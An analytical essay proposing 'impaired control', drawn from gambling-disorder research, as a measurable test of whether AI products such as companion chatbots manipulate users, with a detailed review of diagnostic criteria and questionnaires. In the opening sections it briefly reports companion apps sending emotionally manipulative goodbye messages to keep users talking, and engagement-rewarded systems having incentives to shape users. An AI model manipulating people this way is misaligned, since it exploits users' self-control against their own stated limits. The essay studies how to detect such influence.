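# Impaired Control as a Test for Manipulative AI Influence

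## The proposed test and the terms it needs

Impaired control is the clinical name for a person's repeated failure to keep a limit they set on their own behaviour. Clinicians look for it mainly in gambling disorder, the diagnosis for persistent and harmful gambling. Researchers and regulators now worry that some AI products, especially chatbots, keep people using them in a similar way. They often call this "manipulation", which is hard to define and even harder to measure. The impaired-control test is a proposed way to measure it, and counts an AI influence as manipulative when that influence makes people fail to keep limits they set for themselves.

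A user of an AI companion, a chatbot built to act as a friend or partner, opens the app at ten in the evening, planning to stay twenty minutes, and stays two hours. He has resolved to stop doing this, but most nights he does it anyway. Did the product manipulate him, and what measurement would show that it did?

The case is invented but realistic. *Frictionless Love* (2026) looks for six signs of behavioural addiction (addiction to an activity instead of a substance) in users' accounts of companion apps. In one account, a user keeps reinstalling the app soon after trying to quit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that such apps frequently send emotionally manipulative messages just as a user is leaving, and that these messages keep people talking after they meant to leave.

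An app log showing two hours of use a night is weak evidence of impaired control, since a contented user who planned on two hours would leave the same log. Asking the user beforehand how long he intends to stay would reveal whether he had planned on, say, only twenty minutes, and a month of such answers would show whether he habitually stays longer than he intends. Asking whether he has tried to cut down, and whether he succeeded, distinguishes a man who cannot keep his limit from one who has stopped caring about it. These answers describe only the user, so to learn about the product, someone has to vary it, for instance by giving some users a version without the goodbye messages and checking whether they keep their limits better.

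Even a large gap between what people intend and what they do may not show impaired control. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay on technology and addiction, cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had tried to spend less time on their phones. The essay also notes that most people say they want to sleep more, and nobody calls that shortfall an addiction. People may feel regret only because they want to do two things and have time for one.

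### Two readings of the test

On the criterion reading, causing impaired control is what makes an influence manipulative. Because this is a claim about what manipulation is, it must hold in every case. Its defender must show that every influence that causes impaired control is manipulative and that every manipulative influence causes impaired control. The defender must also show that the impaired control is what makes the influence manipulative, since two things can go together without one explaining the other. One clear counterexample would refute the claim. A series of thrillers that keeps a reader up past her bedtime every night might impair her control without manipulating her, and a swindler who deceives his victim once might manipulate her without making her break any resolution. Whether either is a real counterexample depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

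On the evidence reading, caused impaired control is one fallible sign of manipulation, much as fever is a sign of infection. Exceptions do not refute it. Its defender needs a difference in rates, which Bayes' rule makes exact. Write M for "this influence is manipulative" and I for "this influence causes impaired control":

odds of M given I = prior odds of M × P(I | M) / P(I | not M)

Suppose 60% of manipulative designs cause impaired control and 20% of innocent ones do. Finding impaired control then triples the odds that a design is manipulative. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the finding raises the odds by only 20%. The evidence reading therefore depends on these two rates, and to estimate them someone must first sort a set of designs into manipulative and innocent by some other method.

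Both readings also require establishing what caused the man in the example to keep going. Loneliness or insomnia could keep him online with any app, or with none, and then his failure to stop would be evidence about his life more than about the product.

No one appears to have proposed the whole test, though several authors come close. Ye's *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* argues that EU law should treat addictive designs as a kind of dark pattern, an interface design that tricks or pushes users into doing things they did not mean to do. Ye adds that users tend to blame themselves for a loss of control that the design produced. But Ye identifies manipulation using a theory of hidden influence and treats addiction as one of its expected results. The impaired-control test instead infers manipulation from lost control.

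Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis (2023), in *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces*, reviewed 43 papers and identified eleven designs that capture attention, including infinite scroll. According to Ye, the features these designs share include a lost sense of time and control, followed by regret. This is close to impaired control, though losing track of time differs from breaking a resolution. In the clinical literature, Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, in *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, examine how features of games, gambling sites and social networks affect users' capacity for control. They offer no test of manipulation, and they caution that the gaming studies collected data at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a feature caused the problem.

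Anthropic has written something similar into the guidance for its chatbot Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) accepts the forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because they value it, as they would a trusted friend, and not because they feel a compulsion. This is an aim for the product, and someone would still have to work out how to tell these two groups of users apart.

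### Persuasion, engagement design and manipulation

Persuasion here means trying to change what someone believes or does by means they can weigh, such as arguments or evidence. Engagement design means choosing product features to increase how long or how often people use a product. Examples include autoplay and notifications sent when a user has been away for a day. Neither term implies wrongdoing.

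As a first working definition, manipulation is influence that is wrong in how it works on a person's choices, short of force. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) divides the idea into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Roughly, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Impaired control is not one of the four axes, but it could fit in two quite different roles, either as a form of harm or as a trace that covert influence leaves behind.

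### The diagnoses

The American Psychiatric Association first listed excessive gambling as a disorder in 1980, when it added "pathological gambling" to the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The National Research Council's *Pathological Gambling* (1999) credits this largely to Robert Custer, a clinician who had treated gamblers for years, and notes that nobody tested the criteria beforehand. The manual classed it as an impulse-control disorder, alongside kleptomania and pyromania.

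The fifth edition, DSM-5, moved the gambling diagnosis to the substance-related and addictive disorders in 2013 and renamed it gambling disorder. It also dropped the criterion on illegal acts, lowered the threshold from five criteria to four, and required the symptoms to occur within twelve months (Stinchfield, McCready and colleagues, 2015, *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria*). The manual's stated reason for the move, quoted in *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*, was evidence that gambling activates reward systems much as drugs do and produces some comparable symptoms. Loss of control alone could not have decided the move, since it is a core feature of both the addictive-behaviour disorders and the impulse-control disorders in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification, according to *Disorders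 Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders*.

A DSM-5 diagnosis requires at least four of these nine signs within twelve months:

1. The person needs to bet more and more money to get the same excitement.
2. Trying to cut down or stop makes them restless or irritable.
3. They have repeatedly tried to control, cut back or stop gambling, and failed.
4. Gambling is often on their mind.
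5. They gamble when they feel distressed.
6. After losing money they come back another day to win it back.
7. They lie to hide how much they gamble.
8. Gambling has cost them, or put at risk, an important relationship, a job or an education.
9. They rely on other people for money when gambling has left them desperate.

Only the third sign, failed attempts to stop, is impaired control in the sense the test needs. A person can qualify without it, since 163 of the 382 combinations of signs that reach the threshold leave it out. Those combinations are not equally common, and the National Research Council reports that failed attempts to stop correlate highly with the other criteria. Still, a high total on a DSM-style checklist does not establish that a person broke a limit they had set for themselves, so a study of chatbot users that reports only the total has not measured impaired control.

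The ICD-11 text for gambling disorder, reproduced in CISMeF's *Gambling disorder*, lists impaired control over gambling as the first of three core features. The other two are increasing priority for gambling over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. A person may have impaired control over when they start gambling, how often, how intensely and how long they gamble, when they stop, and in what setting. The pattern must cause significant distress or impairment and must normally be evident for twelve months, though clinicians can shorten that period in severe cases.

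Gaming disorder has the same three features. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that it affects only a small proportion of people who play video games. The man with the companion app shows impaired control, at least over how long he uses it and when he stops, but nothing in his story shows the other two features. He would not meet the standard for a disorder even if one existed for chatbots. The impaired-control test requires less than a diagnosis does, so a positive result would not mean that a user is ill.

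### Why gambling is the model

Because gambling involves no drug, the explanation for a person losing control over it has to lie in the activity, the person and the circumstances, as it would with a chatbot. Companies also engineer gambling products. Flayelle and colleagues describe phone notifications about bonus bets, free-bet happy hours and offers to cash out early, and cite studies suggesting that such inducements lower gamblers' sense of control. *Dark patterns in online gambling* (McGarrigle, Smith and colleagues, 2025) classifies the industry's deceptive online designs.

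Gambling disorder is also the longest-standing and most studied behavioural addiction, which is why Vansteene, Poupon and colleagues (2026) use it as their reference in *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*. They compiled 75 factors associated with it, from personality traits to other diagnoses, and checked whether each was associated in the same direction with other conditions. Agreement was 92.2% for alcohol use disorder and 98.9% for gaming disorder, but the gaming figure is weaker evidence than it looks because they found data on only 69.3% of the factors. They left out internet and social media addiction as too unspecific, which suggests caution about a category as broad as "AI addiction".

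The model fits chatbots imperfectly because three of the nine DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder (bigger bets, chasing losses and bailouts) are about money, and most chatbot conversations put no money at stake. The criterion of failed attempts to stop applies to chatbot use much more easily.

### Turning the idea into a measure

Operationalizing a concept means stating which observations count as cases of it. The University of Calgary's *NORC Diagnostic Screen for Gambling Problems* operationalizes impaired control with three yes-or-no questions about the past year: whether the person has tried to stop, cut down or control their gambling, whether they have tried and not succeeded, and whether that has happened three or more times. Only a yes to the last question scores a point. The questionnaire therefore distinguishes attempted control from failed control and defines "repeated" as three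 or more times.

An operational definition can also capture a behaviour but omit what made it important. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) turned clinical signs such as loss-chasing and loss of bet-size control into indicators for AI models playing simulated slot machines. These indicators don't imply that a model feels craving. That is reasonable for the study's purpose, but an impaired-control measure for people has to include the person's own intention, because a person who never intended to keep to a limit has not failed to keep to one.

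Validating a measure means gathering evidence that it measures what it should. Stinchfield and colleagues did this for the DSM-5 criteria using eight datasets from Canada, the United States and Spain, covering 3,247 people. They first tested reliability, or consistency, by checking whether the items correlate with one another and whether people get similar scores a week later. Both results met the usual standard. They also tested convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing, and found that the criteria correlated very strongly with older gambling questionnaires.

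Discriminant validity is the reverse, a low correlation with things the measure is not supposed to track. Stinchfield and colleagues set a ceiling of 0.10 and tested the criteria against age, sex, income and similar variables. Fewer than half of the correlations in their table are that small in absolute value. More importantly, these comparisons are easier than the ones a measure of impaired control over chatbot use would need. That measure would have to be distinct from low mood and from ordinary enthusiasm, and low correlations with age and sex would not show that it is.

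They then measured classification accuracy using sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test identifies, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it rules out. In one Ontario dataset, where 31% of the participants came from gambling treatment, the criteria identified 92% of the treatment group and ruled out 98% of the others. Of those who tested positive, 96% were in treatment, but that figure depends on how common the condition is. If the same test were applied to 10,000 people of whom 100 had the disorder, it would flag 92 of those 100 and 198 people without the disorder, so more than two thirds of the positives would be false. The same would apply to a test of AI designs if manipulative ones turned out to be rare.

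All these figures depend on a reference standard, a way of knowing who the true cases are. Gambling disorder has no biological marker, so Stinchfield and colleagues used enrolment in treatment, which they admit is imperfect. They preferred it because an earlier study had checked DSM-5 against DSM-IV using answers from a single questionnaire, and its own authors thought this overlap may have inflated the 100% sensitivity they found. Anyone measuring error rates for impaired control as a sign of manipulation faces the same problem. Expert raters could judge a companion app's goodbye messages, but they would have to do it without knowing whether users managed to leave. If they call a design manipulative because people lose control over it, the test will always match their ratings, and the comparison won't show whether the test works.

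## What impaired control means

The idea began in the study of drinking, under the name "loss of control". Heather and colleagues (1993) note in *Development of a scale for measuring impaired control over alcohol-consumption* that it has been central to explanations of alcohol dependence since the late eighteenth century. By the early 1970s, most specialists took the phrase literally. According to Miller (1995) in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*, they regarded alcoholism as a disease whose main symptom was that any drink set off drinking the person could not stop. They generally assumed that a bodily reaction to alcohol caused this.

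Marlatt and colleagues tested that assumption in 1973. They asked alcoholics and social drinkers to taste and rate three drinks, and secretly measured how much each person drank. They told half the participants that the drinks contained alcohol and the other half that they did not, but within each half, only some people actually got alcohol. How much people drank depended on whether they believed they were drinking alcohol, not on whether they were. The effect was larger in the alcoholics. This is strong evidence against a chemical trigger, but it doesn't show that the alcoholics were in control, since believing they were drinking alcohol might also set off a binge. Miller also mentions a later replication by Stockwell and colleagues, in which real alcohol did predict craving among severely dependent drinkers.

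Edwards and Gross (1976), in *Alcohol dependence*, suggested a milder description, that control is "variably and intermittently impaired" rather than lost. Their patients said things like "if I go into the pub promises don't mean anything", but Edwards and Gross were unsure whether such people were losing control or deciding not to exercise it. Even when dependence was well established, a new job or a different marriage could restrain a patient's drinking for a time.

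Corless and Dickerson applied the idea to gambling in *Gamblers' Self-Perceptions of the Determinants of Impaired Control* (1989). They separated starting a session from continuing one, and internal influences, such as a low mood, from external ones, such as a win. Someone may rarely enter a casino and still be unable to leave once there. The man with the companion app may likewise fail by opening it or by staying too long. The app's goodbye messages could directly explain only the second failure, because he sees them after he has opened the app.

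Heather and colleagues defined impaired control as "a breakdown of an intention to limit consumption", a definition researchers still quote. It doesn't mention chemistry or disease, so it applies equally well to drinking, betting and scrolling. They also found that impaired control was related to alcohol dependence in general but distinguishable from it.

### The case for making it central

Dickerson and Baron (2000) argued in *Contemporary issues and future directions for research into pathological gambling* that gambling researchers should study self-control instead of the psychiatric diagnosis. The diagnosis covers very different people and many kinds of damage, so it is hard to find anything that predicts it without being part of it. For instance, it is hard to test whether debt causes pathological gambling if money problems help define the condition. Self-control is a single possible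 cause of the damage, and researchers can track it in regular gamblers at real venues before any disorder develops.

In *Conclusions*, the final chapter of their book on gambling, Dickerson and O'Connor (2006) defended the same proposal with several years of further data. They defined impaired self-control as "an inability to consistently maintain preferred limits" on the time and money a person spends gambling. Their studies supported a continuous scale from effortless self-control to an inability to impose any. In one large sample of people who gambled at least weekly, 43% said they sometimes, often or always felt an irresistible urge to continue a session. That figure includes people who felt the urge only sometimes, and it doesn't measure how many broke a limit. Still, it suggests that anyone who studies a popular AI product should expect some ordinary users to struggle with self-control.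 In an earlier chapter, they doubted that psychology can supply a clear line between addictive and ordinary behaviour, since self-control and learning vary by degrees in everyone.

The published definitions differ in a way that matters for the test. Heather and colleagues require only that an intention broke down, whereas Dickerson and O'Connor require an inability. Blaszczynski and Nower, two other gambling researchers, describe repeated failed attempts to resist an urge by someone who genuinely wants to stop. A researcher can observe a failure by comparing what someone planned with what they did, but can only infer an inability. Requiring a wish to stop would also exclude people who only want to limit their use, such as the man who is happy to use his app for twenty minutes. It is therefore safer to count only repeated failures and treat inability as a separate question about causes.

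### How it differs from related ideas

Impaired control is different from heavy use. A man who drinks a bottle of wine every evening, and never intended to drink less, is a heavy drinker without impaired control. If a woman has sworn off cigarettes but still smokes two a week, her control is impaired even though she smokes very little.

**Harm.** Drinking can cause harm without impaired control. A driver who has only the two drinks he planned may still crash. Edwards and Gross made the same point about drinkers who lose a job or develop liver disease without being dependent. The distinction can greatly change estimates of how common alcohol disorders are. Wakefield and Schmitz (2014), in *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, reanalysed two American surveys in which standard criteria had given lifetime rates of 14% and 24%. When they required both harm and a dysfunction, meaning either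 withdrawal symptoms or an inability to stop drinking, the rates fell to 6% and 6.8%. These are not rates of impaired control, because withdrawal alone could meet the second requirement, but they show how many more people looser criteria can include.

**Impulsivity** is a general tendency to act quickly without regard to the consequences. Someone who buys a motorbike on a whim is impulsive but hasn't broken a resolution, while a cautious accountant may exceed his poker budget every week. Courtice, Fox and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Predictive and discriminant validity of the Impaired Control Scale*. *Do Coping Motives and Perceived Impaired Control Mediate the Indirect Links* (2023) makes the same distinction and criticizes research on impulsivity for ignoring what drinkers intended.

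*Does Relationship-Contingent Self-Esteem Play a Role in the Stress to Impaired Control* (2023) notes that some researchers regard impaired control as simply impulsivity about drinking. But *Behavioral Impaired Control over Alcohol* (2026) cites evidence that failed control predicts later alcohol problems even after accounting for five facets of impulsivity. This is weaker evidence for a distinction than it seems, because a questionnaire about drinking should predict drinking problems better than one about personality in any case. A stronger reason to distinguish them is that a person can act rashly without breaking any limit.

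A person can have a craving and still be in control. A former smoker, for example, may long for a cigarette with every coffee and never light one. *Operationalization and measurement of compulsivity across video gaming and gambling behavioral domains* (Muela, Navas et al., 2023) drew on experts who had criticized existing questionnaires for confusing craving with impaired control. Many questions covered strong desire but not whether it threatened the person's control.

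**Compulsivity.** Muela and colleagues describe compulsivity as feeling forced to act despite knowing that the consequences are seriously bad, together with the behaviour that follows. It overlaps with impaired control, since one of the six forms they list is being unable to stop a session, so that it runs longer than planned. But a man who exceeds his two-beer limit every Friday because friends keep buying rounds has impaired control without compulsion if he doesn't feel forced to drink and suffers no serious harm. Laws and company policies that refer to "compulsive" use may therefore mean something narrower than broken limits.

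Habit and impaired control can each occur without the other. A commuter who unlocks her phone in every lift without noticing is acting from habit, but if she has no wish to stop, she has broken no limit. A gambler who promised to stay away, then borrows cash, invents an excuse for his wife and drives forty miles to a casino has carefully planned his lapse. *Considering the Definition of Addiction* (Sussman and Sussman, 2011) makes a similar observation about drug users, who may need to be inventive to get their drug.

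### Why people break their own limits

The definition leaves open what goes wrong when a limit fails, and the answer affects whether the person still governs themselves.

The simplest explanation is that the desire is irresistible. Harry Frankfurt described such a case in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His "unwilling addict" wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on, and Frankfurt called a want of this kind a second-order volition. The addict struggles but always takes the drug, against his own will, though nobody else is forcing him. He still has a view about how to live, but it has no effect on what he does, so he does not govern himself in this part of his life.

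Frankfurt made the desire in his example irresistible, but real cases are seldom so absolute. Sussman and Sussman note that many people seem to grow out of addictions and often stop when they have sufficient reason. Wakefield and Schmitz warn against inferring too much from these recoveries, because loose diagnoses may count many people as addicted whose control was never impaired. Their warning about the statistics is fair, but a desire that a new job or a higher price can overcome is not irresistible, and Edwards and Gross reported such changes in drinkers who were plainly dependent.

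Perhaps, then, the ability to resist is weakened but real. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Hanna Pickard, in *What Is Addiction?* (2013), define addiction as a strong and habitual want that significantly reduces control and leads to significant harm. A person with reduced control still has some, and may resist on some nights and not others, or need a stronger reason to resist than most people would. Heather, whom Muela and colleagues quote, likewise places addiction "somewhere between the extremes of free choice and no choice". On this view, an addicted person partly governs himself and may be partly responsible for each lapse.

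Edwards and Gross's doubt applies here too, because on any one night, a gambler whose ability to stop is weakened can look the same as one who is fully able to stop but chooses not to. Seeing how a gambler responds to stronger reasons to stop helps to tell the two apart. If he leaves on time when his daughter is waiting outside, he has some ability to stop. If he needs much stronger reasons than other gamblers do, that ability may be reduced, though he may just enjoy the game more.

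A third explanation puts the failure in the person's judgment. Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often works by changing what people think is best. At nine o'clock the man with the app judges that twenty minutes is enough, at half past ten he judges that another hour would do no harm, and in the morning he agrees with his earlier self. He never acts against what he thinks at the time. Sussman and Sussman similarly report that attention narrows to the reward and memories of past damage fade. They also describe sharp shifts between states of mind, with behaviour that looks well controlled within each. If this is right, the person governs himself at every moment but not over time, because his decisions don't last the evening. Frankfurt's picture of the unwilling addict, who disagrees with his desire while he acts on it, fits this case badly because the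 man with the app has stopped disagreeing.

The last explanation comes from neuroscience. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems, and that addiction can increase wanting without increasing liking. In experiments they describe, rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer sought food. Yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, which suggests they still liked it. In addiction, the theory is that drugs gradually sensitize the brain circuits that make people want rewards (Cofresí, Bartholow and Piasecki, 2019, *Evidence for incentive salience sensitization as a pathway to alcohol use disorder*). A drinker may then feel drawn to a bar by its sign while expecting little pleasure from going in.

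The theory needs more support when applied to gambling, because gambling delivers no drug that could cause sensitization. Some support comes from people with Parkinson's disease, a few of whom begin to gamble compulsively after starting medicines that act on dopamine receptors. These cases show that changing the dopamine system can produce compulsive gambling, but not whether a slot machine or a chatbot can change the system in a similar way.

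If people can want something more than they like it, the strength of a person's desire is poor evidence of what they value or even enjoy. Holton and Berridge argued in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013) that such wants are strong and largely insulated from a person's beliefs about what is good, but that people can still resist them through self-control. Their account therefore supports the idea that people with impaired control keep a weakened but real ability to resist, and it offers a mechanism for the weakening. The same wanting might also sway a person's judgment, so the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

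Some writers include the mechanism in the definition. *Prehabilitation in Alcohol Dependence as a Treatment Model for Sustainable Outcomes* connects "loss of control" with a state in which people want to drink without liking it and no longer decide consciously. Heather and colleagues' definition is more useful for the impaired-control test because a researcher can establish that people are breaking their limits before knowing why.

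### How gamblers describe it

*I want control and I imagine I have it* (Gerle, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight men and two women in Sweden who had recovered from severe gambling problems, most after several relapses. They described what having and lacking control had been like. The researchers let them say what "control" meant to them instead of supplying a definition.

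Some of the gamblers' accounts fit the unwilling addict closely. Several described becoming two people who argued about whether to continue, and one said that "it's always the bad one that wins over the good one". Other accounts sound more like Holton's shifting judgment. One man reasoned during a session that he would certainly be in trouble if he stopped but might win if he kept going. His debts were real, so this was a calculation of a kind, though he was relying on gambling to pay off debts that gambling had caused.

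The most surprising finding is that people gambled to feel in control. They described entering a "bubble" where they felt calm, competent and absorbed while their finances and family lives deteriorated. As life outside got worse, the bubble became more attractive. Some who felt they were losing control during a session kept gambling to regain it. The gamblers were wrong about how much control they had over themselves and their lives. Gerle and colleagues call this feeling of control "false control" and distinguish it from the "illusion of control", the belief that one can influence the dice or the reels.

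A person whose control is impaired may sincerely report that everything is under control. One participant said he could see the truth only afterwards. Asking users during a chatbot session whether they feel in control could therefore miss the people in most trouble. Comparing their behaviour with a limit they stated earlier would avoid that mistake.

Ten interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, and recruitment may have shaped the accounts. The researchers found participants through two support organizations, one of them Gamblers Anonymous, whose first step is to admit powerlessness over gambling. People who have told their story in such meetings for years may have learned to describe it as a loss of control. Edwards and Gross had the same worry about their patients, who might fit uncertain memories to what others expected of them. The accounts are still good evidence that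 a person can feel both in control and out of control in the same evening, which a single yes-or-no question would miss.

### Hard cases

An enthusiast who plans to spend four hours every evening talking to a chatbot about the history of railways, and is glad afterwards, has broken no limit. Frankfurt's "willing addict" is a harder case. He is as badly addicted as the unwilling addict but delighted to be so, and he would fail if he tried to stop, but he never tries. Courtice and colleagues discuss asking such people whether they believe they could limit their use if they wanted to. Their answers would be predictions, though, and people who have never tried may predict badly.

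A more troubling case is the gambler who loses his rent every month, regrets it, and never resolves to do anything differently. He doesn't have impaired control by the definition, because he had no intention that could break down. Yet he may be less able to stop than someone who sets limits and sometimes breaks them. This matters for the test because a product could keep its users from ever thinking about a limit, by making time hard to notice or by making them feel fully in command. Such a product would produce few broken intentions and might therefore pass the test. Counting every regretted loss as impaired control would be the wrong fix, because it would confuse impaired control with harm again. It is better to record these users separately, as people the measure cannot classify.

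A person who sincerely changes the limit partway through is an even harder case. Wakefield and Schmitz point out that people may drink more than they intended because of social pressure, because the drink has relaxed their goals, because they want a stronger high, or because they no longer feel in control of the choice. A questionnaire that asks only whether people drank more than they intended does not distinguish between these reasons. Suppose a woman plans to spend half an hour with a chatbot on a tax form, discovers that she is owed a large refund, and stays another hour to claim it. The new information gave her a good reason to change her plan. The man with the companion app also changes his mind sincerely, but he does so most nights without learning anything new, and by morning he has gone back on the change.

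Holton's account of weakness of will helps distinguish impaired control from an ordinary change of mind. He regards a resolution as an intention that people form partly to withstand later temptation, and weakness of will as revising it unreasonably. A change of mind under that temptation is therefore suspect, even if it is sincere. Researchers could ask users in advance what would justify staying longer, and ask the next day whether they stand by the change. Either answer can mislead, since a puritanical user may regret an evening that did him good, and a user who has given up trying may approve of anything. But repeatedly revising a limit in the evening and restoring it in the morning is good evidence of impaired control, while a single well-explained revision is hardly any.

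Finally, some people keep their limits only because they have made them hard to break. Gerle and colleagues describe Spelpaus, a national self-exclusion system that Sweden has run since 2019. A gambler can sign up once and shut himself out of almost all licensed gambling, online and in person, for one, three, six or twelve months. If he then stops gambling, he has done what he intended and there is no failure to count, though he might lose control again when the exclusion ends. By Dickerson and O'Connor's definition he might still be impaired, since he may be unable to maintain the limit unaided.

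Self-exclusion seems compatible with self-government, because it is a deliberate and effective way for the gambler to get what he wants. Leaving a bank card at home before a night out works on the same principle. Several of the Swedish gamblers said they began to recover only once they admitted they were not in control and asked for help. It is sensible to record both that the gambler keeps his limit and what he needs to keep it. A user who deletes a companion app every Sunday night to get through the working week may have a perfect record from Monday to Friday, but that record alone would not show how hard the app is to resist.

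## How impaired control is measured, and how well

Researchers usually measure impaired control by asking people about it. Some questionnaires cover limits a person has broken, others cover limits the person expects to break, and several popular ones barely mention limits.

### Questionnaires about limits

Baron, Dickerson and Blaszczynski published the Scale of Gambling Choices in 1995 to measure control over gambling directly. Gamblers rate 18 statements on a scale from "never" to "always". One statement is that they have found it hard to limit their spending on poker machines, and another is that they could easily stop after a few games. Each answer scores one to five points, with reverse scoring for statements that describe good control, so totals range from 18 to 90.

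*Exploring the Limits of ‘Responsible Gambling’* (Dickerson, 2003) reports an average score of 41 in two samples of regular gaming machine players. Someone can reach that score by answering "sometimes" to five statements and "rarely" to the other thirteen. The scores of gamblers in treatment overlapped considerably with those of the regular players. No cutoff would separate the two groups cleanly, so the scale is better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

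O'Connor and Dickerson (2003), in *Impaired control over gambling in gaming machine and off-course gamblers*, gave a shortened version of the scale to 84 men who bet on races and 137 machine players in Adelaide, all of whom gambled at least weekly. The statements clustered in much the same way in both groups, which suggests that the scale measures something common to different kinds of gambling. It may not work as well for chatbot use, because the full scale includes chasing losses, one of the money-related signs that do not carry over.

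O'Connor and Dickerson also found that the scores agreed with measures of involvement in gambling, and they count this as evidence of validity. It is weak evidence, because people who love gambling are heavily involved too. In a further study of more than 200 regular players, Dickerson concluded that the main cause of impaired control was the strong, enjoyable emotion of play, and that longer play and a mildly low mood beforehand added to it. If he is right, a good measure has to distinguish impaired control from enthusiasm and low mood, even though both partly cause it. A correlation between enjoyment and impaired control could mean that enjoyment weakens control, or that people who enjoy gambling are quicker to say they feel an "irresistible urge", and a single survey is not enough to tell which.

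Heather and colleagues' Impaired Control Scale, written for alcohol, scores attempts to limit drinking separately from failures to do so. *Profiles of impulsivity and alcohol use* describes 25 items in three parts. Attempted control is how often drinkers try to limit their drinking, failed control is how often they do not manage it, and perceived control is whether they believe they could. In the version that *Do Coping Motives and Perceived Impaired Control Mediate the Indirect Links* used, drinkers rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. One perceived-control statement is that they would intend to have one or two drinks but end up having many more.

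*Behavioral Impaired Control over Alcohol* reports that most studies use only the part on perceived control. Much of the research on "impaired control" is therefore about what drinkers predict of themselves, and the paper warns that these predictions do not always match behaviour. The items on failed control refer to the past and those on perceived control to the future, but they are otherwise almost identical. Courtice and colleagues note that these two parts largely merge in statistical analyses, while attempted control remains separate.

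A high score for attempted control is ambiguous on its own. It could come from a drinker who tries to drink less every night and fails, or from one who counts her glasses and always stops at two. The score for failed control is needed to tell them apart.

The FocaL Adult Gambling Screen for gaming machines (FLAGS-EGM) has three yes-or-no statements about beginning a session, such as having gambled despite wanting not to, and five about continuing one, such as often spending more time or more money than intended. Schellinck, Schrans and colleagues (2015), in *Construct Development for the FocaL Adult Gambling Screen (FLAGS)*, tested it on 374 regular slot-machine players in Ontario. Between 8% and 15% of the players agreed with each statement about beginning, and between 21% and 26% with each one about continuing. Only 5.6% of the players were problem gamblers on a standard index, so many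 who went over their limits did not have a gambling problem by that measure.

The two sets of statements do not perfectly separate beginning from continuing. Two of the three "beginning" statements are about failing to cut back or stop, which can also result from staying too long each time. One of the "continuing" statements is about gambling with money the person cannot afford to lose, which they might have planned to do. The sets correlate at 0.61, and both passed a standard test of distinctness. Yet the score for beginning correlates more strongly with continued gambling despite harm (0.73) and with negative consequences (0.70) than with the score for continuing. Clearer questions for the man with the companion app would be whether he opened it after deciding not to, and whether he stayed longer than he had planned.

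### Does the score predict what people do next?

If a control questionnaire works, people who score badly should go on to have more trouble limiting themselves. Courtice and colleagues tested this for a cannabis version of the Impaired Control Scale with 147 people in Ontario, aged 19 to 25, who used both cannabis and alcohol at least weekly. The participants filled in the questionnaire and then, every morning for 21 days, reported what they had used the day before and, if they had used cannabis, whether they had found it difficult to limit how much. They repeated this six and twelve months later.

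Participants reported difficulty limiting their use on only about one in twenty of the days they used cannabis. When a participant's score for perceived impaired control rose from one round to the next, reports of difficulty tended to rise over the following three weeks (a standardized coefficient of 0.45). People also used more cannabis and had more negative consequences on days when they found it hard to limit themselves. However, questionnaire scores did not directly predict how much cannabis people used or the consequences.

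In comparisons between people, however, participants with higher average scores for perceived impaired control did not reliably report more difficulty than others, though those with higher scores for attempted control did. A change in one person's perceived-control score was therefore more informative than a high score relative to other people. This suggests that the perceived-control part of the scale is better suited to following the same users over time than to identifying which users are impaired.

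The study cannot show that the scale adds anything beyond impulsivity, because Courtice and colleagues did not measure impulsivity. They tested discriminant validity with alcohol instead, reasoning that a cannabis scale should predict trouble limiting cannabis but not alcohol. Neither part of the scale significantly predicted trouble with alcohol, which Courtice and colleagues call strong evidence that the scale is specific to cannabis.

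The numbers are less convincing. For perceived impaired control, the standardized coefficient over time was slightly higher for alcohol (0.52) than for cannabis (0.45). The alcohol estimate was too uncertain to reach significance, perhaps because the participants drank on fewer days (1,487, compared with 2,411 days of cannabis use). The scale may have predicted trouble with alcohol just as well, in which case it could be measuring generally weak self-control. The earlier finding that failed control over alcohol predicts later problems, even after accounting for impulsivity, is still better evidence that impaired control is distinct from generally weak self-control.

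The daily question also did not establish whether people had tried to limit themselves that day, so "no difficulty" could mean that they succeeded easily or that they never tried. Courtice and colleagues excluded anyone who was in treatment or already trying to cut down, the people most likely to have failed attempts to report. They also left the failed-control part of the scale out of their analysis. Their results mainly support using perceived control, which fits the definition of impaired control as a broken intention less closely than failed control does.

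### Control questions in diagnostic tests

A clinician can ask about the DSM-5 sign of failed attempts to stop in an interview, or gamblers can answer one yes-or-no question about it in a questionnaire. Molander, Månsson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Gambling Disorder Using Semistructured Interviews or Self-Report?*, compared the two methods in 204 Swedish gamblers, from recreational players to people in treatment. In the interview, the clinician keeps asking questions until they can rate a sign as absent, below the threshold or met.

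On the questionnaire, 75% of the gamblers met the control criterion, but only 50% did in the interview. Agreement between the two methods on this criterion was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Molander and colleagues also estimated how severe a person's problem had to be before they were likely to meet each of the nine criteria. By their estimates, the control criterion was the easiest to meet on the questionnaire and differed most between the two methods.

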